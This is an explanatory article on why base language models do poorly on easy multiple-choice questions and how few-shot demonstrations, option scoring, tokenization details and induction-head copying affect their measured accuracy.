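# Few-shot demonstrations and the hidden abilities of base language models

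## What a base model does when it is asked a question

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT began as base models and were then trained further to answer requests. Researchers test models at both stages, often with exam-style questions, and base models can do badly on questions that seem far too easy for them. Putting a few solved examples before the question sometimes raises the score a great deal, even when the examples contain none of the facts needed to answer it. Researchers disagree about how to interpret both the low score and the improvement.

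Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ₋₁, a base model outputs a probability p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) for every token in its vocabulary. Training on trillions of tokens adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that came next. To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The program can either pick the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

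So a base model can rely only on what it has learned about how documents continue. In one recent family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, about 76% of the pretraining tokens came from web pages, 14% from academic documents, 7% from computer code, and the rest from mathematics pages, scientific papers and encyclopedia text (*Olmo 3*, 2025). In such documents, an answer may follow a question, but so may another question or the rest of a worksheet whose answers are at the back.

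Even a wrong answer can be a good continuation. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that textbooks print mistaken solutions in order to explain the mistakes. They found such passages in a public pretraining corpus, including one on a common error with supply and demand. A base model that continues "Answer:" with the wrong option, and then explains why that option is wrong, is therefore predicting textbook text well.

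An instruction-tuned model also predicts the next token. Developers make it by training a base model further on instructions paired with good responses. Special markers separate the instruction from the response, and only errors on the response count towards the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. Many developers then train the model to give more probability to a preferred response than to a rejected one. The marker that opens the response should be absent from the pretraining documents, and in the tuning data a good answer always follows it, so after enough training an answer becomes the likely continuation.

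The distinction between the two kinds of model has become less clear than these definitions suggest. The Olmo 3 developers kept question-and-answer pairs and chat data out of the main pretraining run but allowed them in later stages, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that other developers also mix instruction data into pretraining. A recent base model may have been trained on many solved exercises, so behavior observed in a base model from 2022 may not appear in one from 2026.

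### One easy question, with and without examples

Take a question that a child could answer, in the layout that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, proposed as a standard:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make their food?
 A. oxygen
 B. carbon dioxide
 C. helium
 D. neon
Answer:
```

This is a zero-shot prompt, meaning it contains no solved examples. Each letter in the list has a space before it so that the "B" in the list is the same token as the "B" that should follow "Answer:". Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as two different tokens.

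A person reads this prompt as a request, but to a base model it is a document that breaks off after a colon. The colon is almost the only hint that a letter should come next.

Here is the same question with two demonstrations, that is, solved examples placed in the prompt ahead of it:

```
Question: Which of these animals lays eggs?
 A. dog
 B. horse
 C. hen
 D. cow
Answer: C

Question: Which part of the body do people use to see?
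 A. eyes
 B. ears
 C. nose
 D. knees
Answer: A

Question: Which gas do plants take in to make their food?
 A. oxygen
 B. carbon dioxide
 C. helium
 D. neon
Answer:
```

Researchers call this few-shot prompting. Neither demonstration mentions a plant or a gas, but in both, a single letter follows "Answer:", and then come a blank line and a new question. This pattern makes another single letter much more likely than before after the third "Answer:", whatever the model has learned about plants.

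OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper popularized few-shot prompting, which is now routine. Gu and colleagues used five demonstrations per task, chose them by hand and balanced the answer letters, so that a prompt would not contain four answers of "A" and one of "B".

### Two ways to get an answer

The more obvious way is to let the model write and then look for an answer in what it wrote. Call the prompt x, the generated text G(x) and the program that searches it, the answer extractor, E. Then:

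> answer = E(G(x))

Generation runs until a stopping condition, such as a blank line or a limit on length. The extractor is often a handful of search patterns, for example a lone capital letter, or whatever follows "the answer is". Sometimes it finds nothing. The Greek-language tests in *Evaluating Monolingual and Multilingual Large Language Models for Greek Question Answering* (2026) used a separate label, "No match", for such outputs. The share of outputs in which the extractor does find an allowed answer is the valid-answer rate. (Extractors also make errors of their own.)

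The other way is option scoring, in which the model writes nothing. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write out the procedure behind lm-eval, a widely used open-source testing program. An evaluator appends each possible answer to the prompt in turn and reads off the probability of its tokens. For an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ,

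> log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

and with k options a₁ to aₖ, the model's answer is the one with the largest total:

> answer = argmaxᵢ log P(aᵢ | x)

The options can be the letters, as in the prompt above, or the answers themselves. In the second form, called the cloze format, the evaluator deletes the list from the prompt and compares how probable "oxygen", "carbon dioxide", "helium" and "neon" are after "Answer:". This favours short answers like "neon" over longer ones like "carbon dioxide", because each extra token adds another negative log probability to the sum. Evaluators usually correct for this, most simply by dividing the sum by the number of tokens or characters.

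Greedy decoding and option scoring can give different results for the same model and prompt. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a line break, 0.09 to "B", 0.05 to "A", 0.03 to "C" and 0.02 to "D", and spreads the rest over other tokens. Greedy decoding writes the line break and may never produce a letter. Option scoring compares only the four letters and returns B, the correct answer.

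One reason to use generation is that option scoring needs the model's probabilities, which several commercial models do not provide. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test, chose generation partly for this reason and required each model to put its letter inside an answer tag. It concedes that this may mix knowledge of the subject with skill at following instructions, but argues that this skill is a minimal requirement for a modern model. That defence is fair for the 19 instruction-tuned models in its list, but not for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

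In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) provide some large-scale evidence on what instruction tuning changes. They tested 95 base and instruction-tuned models on nearly 89,000 multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the models generated an answer and an extractor read it. Base models were given a sentence to complete ("the correct answer is:"), while instruction-tuned models were given a direct question. In the other condition, a program had rewritten every option as a statement, such as "Plants take in helium to make their food", and the statement with the lowest surprisal per token counted as the model's choice. Instruction tuning barely changed accuracy on the statements. Small models were less accurate when generating answers than when ranking statements, while large models were far more accurate when generating. Generation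 became the more accurate method at a much smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

Bondielli and colleagues infer that instruction tuning mostly improves how a model turns its probabilities into an answer in the required form, and improves the probabilities themselves much less. This is plausible, but the statement scores are a rough measure because they depend on wording, and for most models the gap between the first and second choice was close to zero. In their control runs, ordinary option scoring, with the question and options in the prompt, also behaved like generation. So although option scoring doesn't require a model to write an answer, it doesn't directly measure what the model knows.

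### Chance accuracy

A model that picks at random among four options gets 25% right on average. This is called chance accuracy, and a score means little unless it is compared with this baseline. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which applies option scoring to trivia questions in several languages, gives a chance accuracy of 0.25 because its questions have four options. Chance accuracy falls as the number of options grows, from 50% for yes-or-no questions to about 11% for MMLU-Pro, a harder exam whose questions mostly have nine or ten options.

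Scores from pure guessing also vary around the 25% expected by chance on four-option questions. With 100 questions, the standard deviation is about 4.3 percentage points, so a score of 30% is weak evidence that a model is doing better than guessing. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points.

Under free generation, a model can score below chance because an output without a valid answer counts as wrong. On four-option questions, a model that guesses every time scores 25% on average, but one that guesses half the time and otherwise gives no answer scores 12.5%. A score far below chance is therefore a reason to read the outputs before concluding anything about what the model knows.

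Real base models do score near chance. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports 25.9% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects on which guessing would score about 25%, for a one-billion-parameter base model trained on 400 billion tokens. A comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, scored 26.9% after training on ten times as much text. Both figures come from the lettered format.

### Why researchers still test base models

Almost nobody outside research talks to a base model, but developers use its test scores to check whether training is going well before they have spent the computing budget. According to *Olmo 3*, making the base model takes over 90% of that budget. The Olmo team built a suite of 43 tasks for these checks. Small models score at chance on much of it, so for early decisions the team instead looks at the probability of the correct answer text, which can improve steadily while accuracy is still at chance.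 Gu and colleagues note that others need the scores to choose a base model for further training.

The Ling Team at Ant Group writes in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) that benchmark scores don't reflect what base models can do, because the models are poor at following instructions and formats. The team found that Qwen2-7B-Base did not attempt the task on 20 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval (12.19%). They responded with clearer task descriptions, demonstrations, a suitable opening for the model to continue, and rules for when to stop it.

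Researchers also use base models as a baseline when studying the effects of later training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with a version trained further by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The base model generated the text, but the study substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Researchers can only find out what the other 96% consists of by running the base model.

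A gain is the difference between the scores before and after training, so an error in the "before" score is also an error in the claimed gain. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including one in which even random rewards seemed to raise a model's mathematics score by 21.4 percentage points. In most of the seven, the starting model's score was well below what its makers or independent testers had published for it. Better formats and answer parsing, proper generation settings and few-shot prompts might have produced much of the improvement without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared published numbers and did not rerun both models under one setup, so a better setup might have raised the "after" scores too. This objection is weaker for the papers whose trained model scored below the properly tested base model.

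### What a failure on an easy question could mean

A base model's test score can be very misleading. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open base model from 2022, on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. It got 72.4% right in the cloze format but only 26.5% in the lettered format, which is about chance. After reading its outputs on related tests, they concluded that the model was failing to follow the task and its format. They remark that if the lettered format had been standard, researchers might well have decided that the training data was garbage and wasted a great deal of working and computing time on the wrong problem.

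Chan and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from such cases. They argue that a wrong answer counts against a model's reasoning only if the output was an attempt at the right answer, which can't be assumed with a base model. They call this the instruction-following confound and apply it to correct answers too. They gave 13 base models thousands of prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and matching prompts in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner." Most of the models completed both kinds with the clause that the prompt had not yet repeated. This one copying rule produces a valid inference in the first case and a fallacy in the second.

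It is unclear how far this result generalizes. The experiment used two sentence templates and no instruction-tuned models, so it cannot show that tuning fixes the problem. The copying rule also would not help with the question about plants, because all four gases appear exactly once and something else would have to lead the model to carbon dioxide. Chan and colleagues also accept that base scores often correlate with scores after further training, which is most of what a developer needs from them. But they doubt that demonstrations remove the confound, since a model may learn only what the examples look like.

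If a base model gets the plant question wrong, it may have the ability but not have been prompted in a way that brings it out, which is an elicitation failure. Or it may lack something the task needs, which is a missing capability. The score is the same in both cases, so failing an easy task doesn't by itself show whether the model lacks the ability.

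## Copied options, boilerplate and run-on text

Counting right answers gives the same score to a wrong choice and a page of exam instructions, but an evaluator who reads the outputs can tell them apart. Many failures of base models follow a few patterns, which the plant question illustrates. The continuations of that question below are invented examples, not model outputs. In these examples, the answer extractor takes the first capital letter that stands alone.

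### Five habits

Option copying means repeating or extending the list of options instead of choosing from it. A constructed example:

```
Answer:
 A. oxygen
 B. carbon dioxide
 C. helium
 D. neon
 E. argon
```

When a model copies the list of options instead of choosing one, the extractor records its answer as "A". If each letter is correct equally often, a model that copied the list every time would score 25%, exactly chance accuracy.

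In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model that wrote its solutions to school mathematics problems as numbered lists. Liu shuffled the steps and had the model continue from there to the final answer. In 79.6% of the errors, the model started a list again with "1." and gave no answer. So instruction tuning doesn't always remove the habit of writing lists, at least in a model of this size.

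Boilerplate is the stock text that surrounds questions in documents. After "Answer:", a base model might write this (constructed):

```
 ______________________ (1 mark)

Turn over for the next question
```

Here the extractor finds no letter at all, and the output counts as wrong.

A model may also write more questions instead of an answer. For example, it leaves a blank line after "Answer:" and continues with "Question: Which gas do animals breathe out?" and four new options. If generation stops at a blank line, the evaluator gets an empty output. If generation continues, the extractor takes the "A" from the new options and records it as the answer to the question about plants.

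Run-on text is less harmful. The model writes "B", then a blank line, then a new question with its own options and answer, say "D". An extractor that takes the first letter correctly returns "B", but one that takes the last letter returns "D". Stopping at the blank line solves the problem.

Finally, the model may give the right answer in a form that the scorer can't match. For example, an extractor that matches only a lone capital letter will miss "CO2, which enters through the leaves", even though a teacher would accept it.

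### The prompt fits many kinds of document

The text of the plant question, up to and including "Answer:", could come from a quiz that prints each answer under its question. It could equally come from a question bank with the answers in a separate file, an exam sheet with a line to write on, or a forum thread in which somebody has pasted their homework. A model trained to predict text has to allow for all of these. If d stands for the kind of document, x for the prompt and y for the next piece of text, then

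> p(y | x) = Σ_d p(d | x) · p(y | x, d)

In words, the probability of a continuation is its probability in each kind of document, weighted by how likely that kind is given the prompt. The following numbers are invented:

| Kind of document | Probability given the prompt | Typical next text | Probability of that text in such a document | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with answers | 0.30 | "B" | 0.80 | 0.24 |
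| Question bank without answers | 0.40 | blank line, then a question | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Exam sheet | 0.20 | line to write on | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Forum thread | 0.10 | a sentence of chat | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Greedy decoding picks the blank line, because 0.36 is the largest product. Sampling would produce "B" in about a quarter of runs. Yet in the one kind of document where an answer comes next, this imaginary model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.80. It can answer the question, but most of its probability goes to documents in which nobody does. (A textbook that prints a wrong answer on purpose would add a further row.)

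Each new token also changes the probabilities of the documents. By Bayes' rule, after the model has written y,

> p(d | x, y) ∝ p(d | x) · p(y | x, d)

If a blank line follows "Answer:", the text is unlikely to be a quiz with answers, so another question almost certainly comes next. If "B" follows instead, the text is almost certainly a quiz with answers, and more questions are likely because a quiz seldom ends after one. Predicting likely text therefore explains both why a model may never answer and why it may answer and then run on. It also suggests that demonstrations help because they make a quiz with answers more likely from the start.

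This account describes what an ideal predictor of web text would do. A trained network need not contain anything like a list of document types, and the probabilities in the second column would be difficult to measure. Two papers offer some indirect support. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, note that a model trained on a broad corpus generates a much wider range of text than a question-answering dataset contains. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measured how much probability models put on the listed answers to MMLU questions. The average was about 0% with neither the question nor the options in the prompt, and about 67% with only the options. Adding the question to the options raised it by only about three points. So a question on its own gives a model little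 information about which strings count as answers. However, some of the models behind these averages were instruction-tuned, and a model could concentrate probability on the listed strings without recognizing a quiz.

### Copying and induction heads

A model probably repeats a list it has just been given partly because of how the networks work. The mixture of documents doesn't fully explain the repetition, because few documents print the same four options twice in a row.

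Modern language models are transformers, networks built from layers, and each layer contains many attention heads. An attention head works at one position in the text at a time. It gives a weight to each earlier position and carries information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind of head that completes repeated sequences. If token A came before token B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes B more likely:

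> [A][B] … [A] → [B]

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads raise the probability of "sat on the mat". In the simplest version, two heads in different layers do this together. Suppose the model has just written "A" after the plant question.

1. A head in an earlier layer has already copied information about each token to the position after it. The first full stop in the option list therefore carries the information that "A" came before it.
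2. At the current position, the induction head compares the current token, "A", with this stored information. The full stop after the first "A" matches, so it gets a large weight.
3. The head then raises the probability of the token at that position, a full stop.

The model writes the full stop. The list already contains four full stops, one after each letter, so matching a single token is no longer enough. But induction heads can also match on several recent tokens, and only one place in the list has "A" followed by a full stop. The next token there is "oxygen", followed by a line break, then "B", and so on down the list. The standard layout puts a space before each letter, which makes the first match exact.

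It is harder to say where literal copying would begin, because "Answer:" appears only once in the zero-shot prompt. If the tokenizer treats a colon as a separate token, the only earlier colon comes between "Question" and "Which", and copying from there would repeat the question. Literal copying would not produce "E. argon" either, because "neon" is followed by "Answer:" in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that similar circuits also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier tokens only resemble the current ones. The four option lines form such a pattern, since each has a letter, a full stop and a gas, and "E. argon" would continue it.

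The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues use this in their formal definition, which tests heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and must make that token more likely to come next.

Their evidence for the heads' wider importance is strongest in small models. In 34 transformers, they found that induction heads formed early in training, at the same time as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the improvement. For large models, they describe their evidence as mainly correlational. They measured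 the improvement by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a very different task from answering an exam question.

Large base models also have induction heads. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) looked for them in the base model OPT-66B. The heads that mattered for few-shot prompting generally scored higher on matching earlier tokens than those that mattered for zero-shot prompting. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that disabling induction heads harms few-shot performance more than zero-shot. If so, some of the machinery that may produce option copying also lets a model benefit from demonstrations.

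Copying would also be difficult to remove. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an earlier pruning experiment in which total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute. Copying also need not be word for word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or expressions by meaning. When they disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

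The link between this and option copying is an inference, but there is more direct evidence for another kind of copying. Liu gave models written solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, followed by a marker where the model should give the answer. In one version, Liu changed every number in the solution. In another, Liu kept the correct answer in place but made the other numbers wrong. If a model worked out the answer from the intermediate steps, the second version should have helped very little.

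Keeping the correct answer in a solution whose other numbers were wrong raised accuracy a lot. The base version of Qwen got 0.5% right when all the numbers were wrong, 73.5% when only the answer was intact, and 75.5% with a fully correct solution. For the base version of Gemma, the figures were 0.5%, 34.0% and 43.5%. When Liu put a wrong number at the end of the solution, base Qwen copied it in 71.5% of cases and base Gemma in 30.0%. These base models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the copying must come from pretraining. Instruction tuning made it stronger in Gemma.

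The evidence from the base version of Llama is less clear. It scored only 6.5% even when given a correct solution, which Liu attributes to a collapse of the answer format. With four demonstrations, it scored 98.5% and copied wrong final numbers 89% of the time. Liu points out that the demonstrations both supplied the format and showed examples of copying, so this result can't establish that the model had a tendency to copy before it saw them.

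This evidence is mostly from very small models, and it concerns numbers in arithmetic rather than options in a list. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models in the same study copied wrong final numbers far less often. Shuffling the steps of a solution did much more damage on logic puzzles with lettered answers than in arithmetic, as one would expect if there was no final number to copy. Chan and colleagues found that base models copied clauses, which are somewhat closer to options because they are pieces of sentences. But copying a whole list still differs from copying the last number, because it doesn't produce an answer.

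### One answer, several wordings

A model can also spread its probability over several ways of saying the same thing. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, where a surface form is a particular string of characters. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the correct option was written as "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability. The ranking changed because people rarely write "U.S. of A.", not because the model's population estimates had changed.

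The problem mostly affects the cloze format, where the prompt doesn't list the options. Suppose that a model gives these probabilities to complete answers to the plant question (the numbers are constructed):

| Answer text | Among the options? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide | yes | 0.14 |
| CO2 | no | 0.18 |
| Carbon dioxide | no | 0.08 |
| the carbon dioxide in the air | no | 0.04 |
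| oxygen | yes | 0.16 |
| Oxygen | no | 0.05 |
| O2 | no | 0.03 |
| helium | yes | 0.01 |
| neon | yes | 0.01 |

The four ways of naming carbon dioxide have a total probability of 0.44, and the three ways of naming oxygen total 0.24, so the model puts much more probability on the right gas. But option scoring compares only one wording of each, 0.14 for "carbon dioxide" and 0.16 for "oxygen", and returns oxygen. If "carbon dioxide" is two tokens and "oxygen" is one, dividing the log probabilities by length would correct this error (−0.98 against −1.83), but only because the right answer happens to be longer.

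Wiegreffe and colleagues turned the idea into a quantity. For each option ℓ in the list of options L, let G(ℓ) be the set of all strings with the same meaning, including ℓ itself. Then

> competition = Σ_ℓ [ P(G(ℓ) | x) − P(ℓ | x) ]

In the example this is (0.44 − 0.14) + (0.24 − 0.16) = 0.38. Nobody can list every synonym for a real question, so they derived a limit that needs only the listed options. Let M be the total probability of those options. The competition can't exceed 1 − M, and it can't change the model's choice if

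> 1 − M < P(top option) − P(second option)

One of their illustrations gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be 0.45, still below 0.55. In the plant example, 0.68 is left over and the gap between the options is only 0.02, so counting synonyms could reverse the ranking.

Lettered options leave much less room for competition. After one demonstration in this format, all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested put nearly all their probability on the listed letters, but this did not always make them more accurate.

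Surface form competition is better established than the number of errors it causes. Holtzman and colleagues tried to remove it from COPA, a test in which a model chooses between two causes or two effects. One question begins "The bar closed because", and GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3am". They then reversed the sentences and compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each cause. The model now scores the same string in both cases, so neither option can gain an advantage from its wording, and GPT-3 chose 3 a.m. In the original version, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" also lowered the answer's log probability from about −16 to −20. In the reversed version, the log probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 with either time.

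These illustrations are convincing, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence. Holtzman and colleagues write that ordinary probability scoring does better on the reversed test because the wordings no longer compete. In their results for eight model sizes, it did better for four, the same for one and worse for three, including the largest. The biggest improvement was 4.0 percentage points. Reversing a sentence can make it less natural, which may have hidden a benefit. Still, on COPA at least, competition between wordings does not seem to have lowered these models' accuracy much on average.

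When the model writes freely, the same variety of wordings can instead cause the extractor to miss a correct answer. Holtzman and colleagues observe that a generated answer is likely to be valid as long as most of the probability goes to valid strings. In the example, greedy decoding could well produce "CO2", which is correct but which the extractor doesn't recognize.

### A space at the end of the prompt

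Sometimes the cause is a single character. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in a post of January 2026 on ways to get accurate labels from base models, noticed that an earlier team's prompts ended with a space. When they looked at the most probable next tokens in zero-shot prompts, they saw mostly numbers, although the tasks called for words. They give this pair of real outputs:

| Prompt | Start of the model's output |
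|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | " Paris..." |
| "The capital of France is " (with a final space) | "1300KM from Spain..." |

This happens because Llama's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word after it, so " Paris" is a single token. In the training text, the token "is" is therefore followed by the token " Paris". When a prompt ends in a space, that space becomes a token by itself, and the model has to predict what comes next. In ordinary English text, a word rarely follows a lone space token, because the tokenizer would have joined the two. A number often does, because the tokenizer doesn't join numbers to the space before them, so a number is a reasonable prediction.

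The models in these experiments, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, had to label statements "True" or "False". Even when the prompt ended in a space, they gave more probability to " True" and " False", which have a leading space, than to "True" and "False", as if the correct text had two spaces before the label. An evaluator who scored only the tokens without a leading space would have measured the less likely ones.

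Removing the final space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly, and it helped more when the prompt contained demonstrations with randomly drawn answers. Shrivastava and colleagues say only that the space "may have harmed performance" in the earlier study. They could not reliably reproduce that study's main method, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two sets of results comes from the space. The prompt for the plant question should end directly after the colon. If a space follows the colon, the natural next token is no longer the one used in the option list, which combines a space with "B".

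### Ignorance and refusal

None of these outputs shows that a model can't identify which gas plants take in. "1300KM from Spain" doesn't show whether Llama can name the capital of France, and the same model did name it when the space was removed. A clear "A" in answer to the plant question would be better evidence of inability, though even that could come from a bias toward the first letter.

An instruction-tuned model may decline to answer because later training made declining more likely for certain requests. A base model has had no such training, but it can still write something that looks like a refusal because people write such things on forums. Holtzman and colleagues mention that generic answers such as "I don't know" often get a high probability. A base model that writes this phrase is predicting a common reply, so the phrase shouldn't count as a report on the model's own knowledge.

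Some evaluations do record these failures separately. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested 28 models on causal reasoning and sorted their errors into types. Empty responses, repetition and failures to follow instructions have their own categories, apart from calculation errors and incorrect reasoning.

A single accuracy figure loses this information. Suppose three models each get 20 out of 100 four-option questions right. The first always chooses a letter and scores about what guessing would give. The second, a base model, chooses a letter on only 25 questions, gets 20 of them right, and writes boilerplate on the rest. The third, an instruction-tuned model, also gets 20 out of 25 right but declines to answer the other 75. Guessing on 25 questions would give about six right answers, so the second and third models almost certainly have some of the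 ability being tested, although the 25 questions may have been the easiest.

The valid-answer rate is 100% for the first model and 25% for the other two, so it distinguishes guessing from not answering, but not boilerplate from refusal. It also doesn't detect option copying, because an extractor that takes the first letter finds a valid "A" in every copied list. A long run of "A" answers is a good reason to check the output file for copied options.

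## How a few examples change what the model writes next

Adding solved examples to the prompt changes most of these habits at once. Researchers call it in-context learning when examples in the prompt make a model better at a task without changing its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains the effect with the same idea as the earlier table of document types, and treats each demonstration as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing.

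Xie and colleagues give the example of a three-line prompt: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word, although neither example mentions Curie. Xie and colleagues suppose the pretraining text contains many short biographies that give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the later sentences of such a page better if it has recognized from the earlier ones that the page is a biography. The same inference then works on the three-line prompt, even though nobody would publish those lines as a page.

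They call the hidden property of the document a concept, θ, and write

> p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt) dθ

This is the earlier sum over kinds of document, with an integral because concepts can vary continuously. The demonstrations do their work in the second factor. If D₁ to Dₙ are the demonstrations and d is a kind of document, then Bayes' rule gives, in the simplest case,

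> p(d | D₁, …, Dₙ) ∝ p(d) · p(D₁ | d) · … · p(Dₙ | d)

### Three demonstrations, in numbers

Suppose there are only three kinds of document, with invented numbers throughout. Before any demonstration, the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a quiz with short answers, 0.5 to a question bank without answers, and 0.3 to some other web page. A passage in the form of a demonstration (a question, four options, one letter, a blank line) has a probability of 0.9 in the quiz, 0.1 in the question bank, and 0.02 on the other web page.

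After one demonstration, the products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. They add up to 0.236, and 0.18 is about 76% of that. Each further demonstration multiplies by the same three numbers again:

| Kind of document | No demonstrations | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with short answers | 20% | 76% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Question bank without answers | 50% | 21% | 3% | 0.3% |
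| Web page | 30% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

The exact wording of any demonstration would have a tiny probability in all three kinds of document, but only the ratios between those probabilities matter. One demonstration is nine times as probable in a quiz as in a question bank, so it multiplies the odds that the document is a quiz rather than a question bank by nine.

Now suppose that in a quiz the model gives "B", the right answer to the plant question, a probability of 0.8, and that it never writes a lone "B" in the other two kinds of document. The probability of "B" is then 0.16 with no demonstrations, 0.61 with one, 0.78 with two and almost 0.80 with three, and more demonstrations can't raise it above 0.8. If the model had learned nothing about plants and gave each letter 0.25 in a quiz, three demonstrations would raise "B" to about 0.25, and more would not raise it further. On this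 account, demonstrations can raise a score a lot, but no higher than the model's accuracy in the right kind of document.

The calculation probably overstates how much the second and third demonstrations add. It treats the demonstrations as independent once the kind of document is fixed, but a question bank that includes one answer is quite likely to include others.

### What the theory assumes

Xie and colleagues prove a result for a setting much simpler than the web. They assume that a hidden Markov model generates every pretraining document. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step, and the concept fixes the probabilities of the moves. They also assume that the language model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt occurs in pretraining. In the prompt, every demonstration is k tokens long and ends in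 a one-token answer, and the separator between demonstrations doesn't strongly favor one concept over another.

Under these and some more technical assumptions, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, provided that for every concept θ other than the right one, θ*,

> Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side is the difference between the two concepts' predictions, summed over the k tokens of a demonstration. The right side is the error that comes from joining unrelated examples. A biography doesn't go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join is evidence against the correct concept, and the text inside the demonstrations has to outweigh it. The plant prompt is a mild case, because a children's quiz might well jump from hens to eyes to plants. The sum covers the tokens of the question as well as the answer, so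 the questions are evidence too. Longer demonstrations therefore help, and even when the condition fails, the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

Nearly all of these assumptions fail for real prompts. Human language is not a hidden Markov model, a trained network only approximates its training distribution, and evaluators use perhaps five demonstrations. Answers are often several tokens long. Separators also carry information, since a row of hash signs is more likely to appear in a code file than in a school quiz.

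The most important assumption here is that the right concept occurs in pretraining. Xie and colleagues tested it by training small networks on GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens in all, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the length of the demonstrations and with their number, which ranged from 0 to 64. But in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from the training data. It also failed when the training documents all shared one concept, which left nothing to infer, and when the moves between states were random. So the theory explains how demonstrations can help a model identify a familiar task, but it explains little about unfamiliar ones. Xie and colleagues speculate that a model could perform some new tasks by combining known content with general operations such as copying or reordering.

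The GINC results also suggest that this kind of inference doesn't depend on induction heads. LSTMs, an older type of network that normally has no attention heads, scored 95.8% in a setting where a 16-layer transformer scored 84.7%. Xie and colleagues think the LSTMs may have done well because they resemble the process that generated the data, so the ranking might not hold for natural text. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) still lists two basic questions as open: how a model acquires concepts from a pretraining corpus, and how demonstrations lead it to the relevant one.

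### Copying a more useful pattern

A model still copies when it is given demonstrations, but it has a better pattern to copy. In the plant prompt with two demonstrations, an induction head that matches "Answer:" leads the model to predict a letter, and the model repeats the pattern of a question followed by one short answer.

The demonstrations make option copying less likely, because neither one repeats its list of options after "Answer:". They also make boilerplate less likely, because an exam sheet with lines to write on would have had a line after the question about eggs. A model that skipped the answer and wrote another question when it had no demonstrations will still write the question, but only after it writes a letter. An answer such as "CO2, which enters through the leaves" becomes improbable because every answer so far is one capital letter, so answers are easier to extract.

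The exception is run-on text, which demonstrations should make more likely because they place another question after each answer. The model can also repeat the "C" or "A" of an earlier answer, and this bias depends on which examples the evaluator picked.

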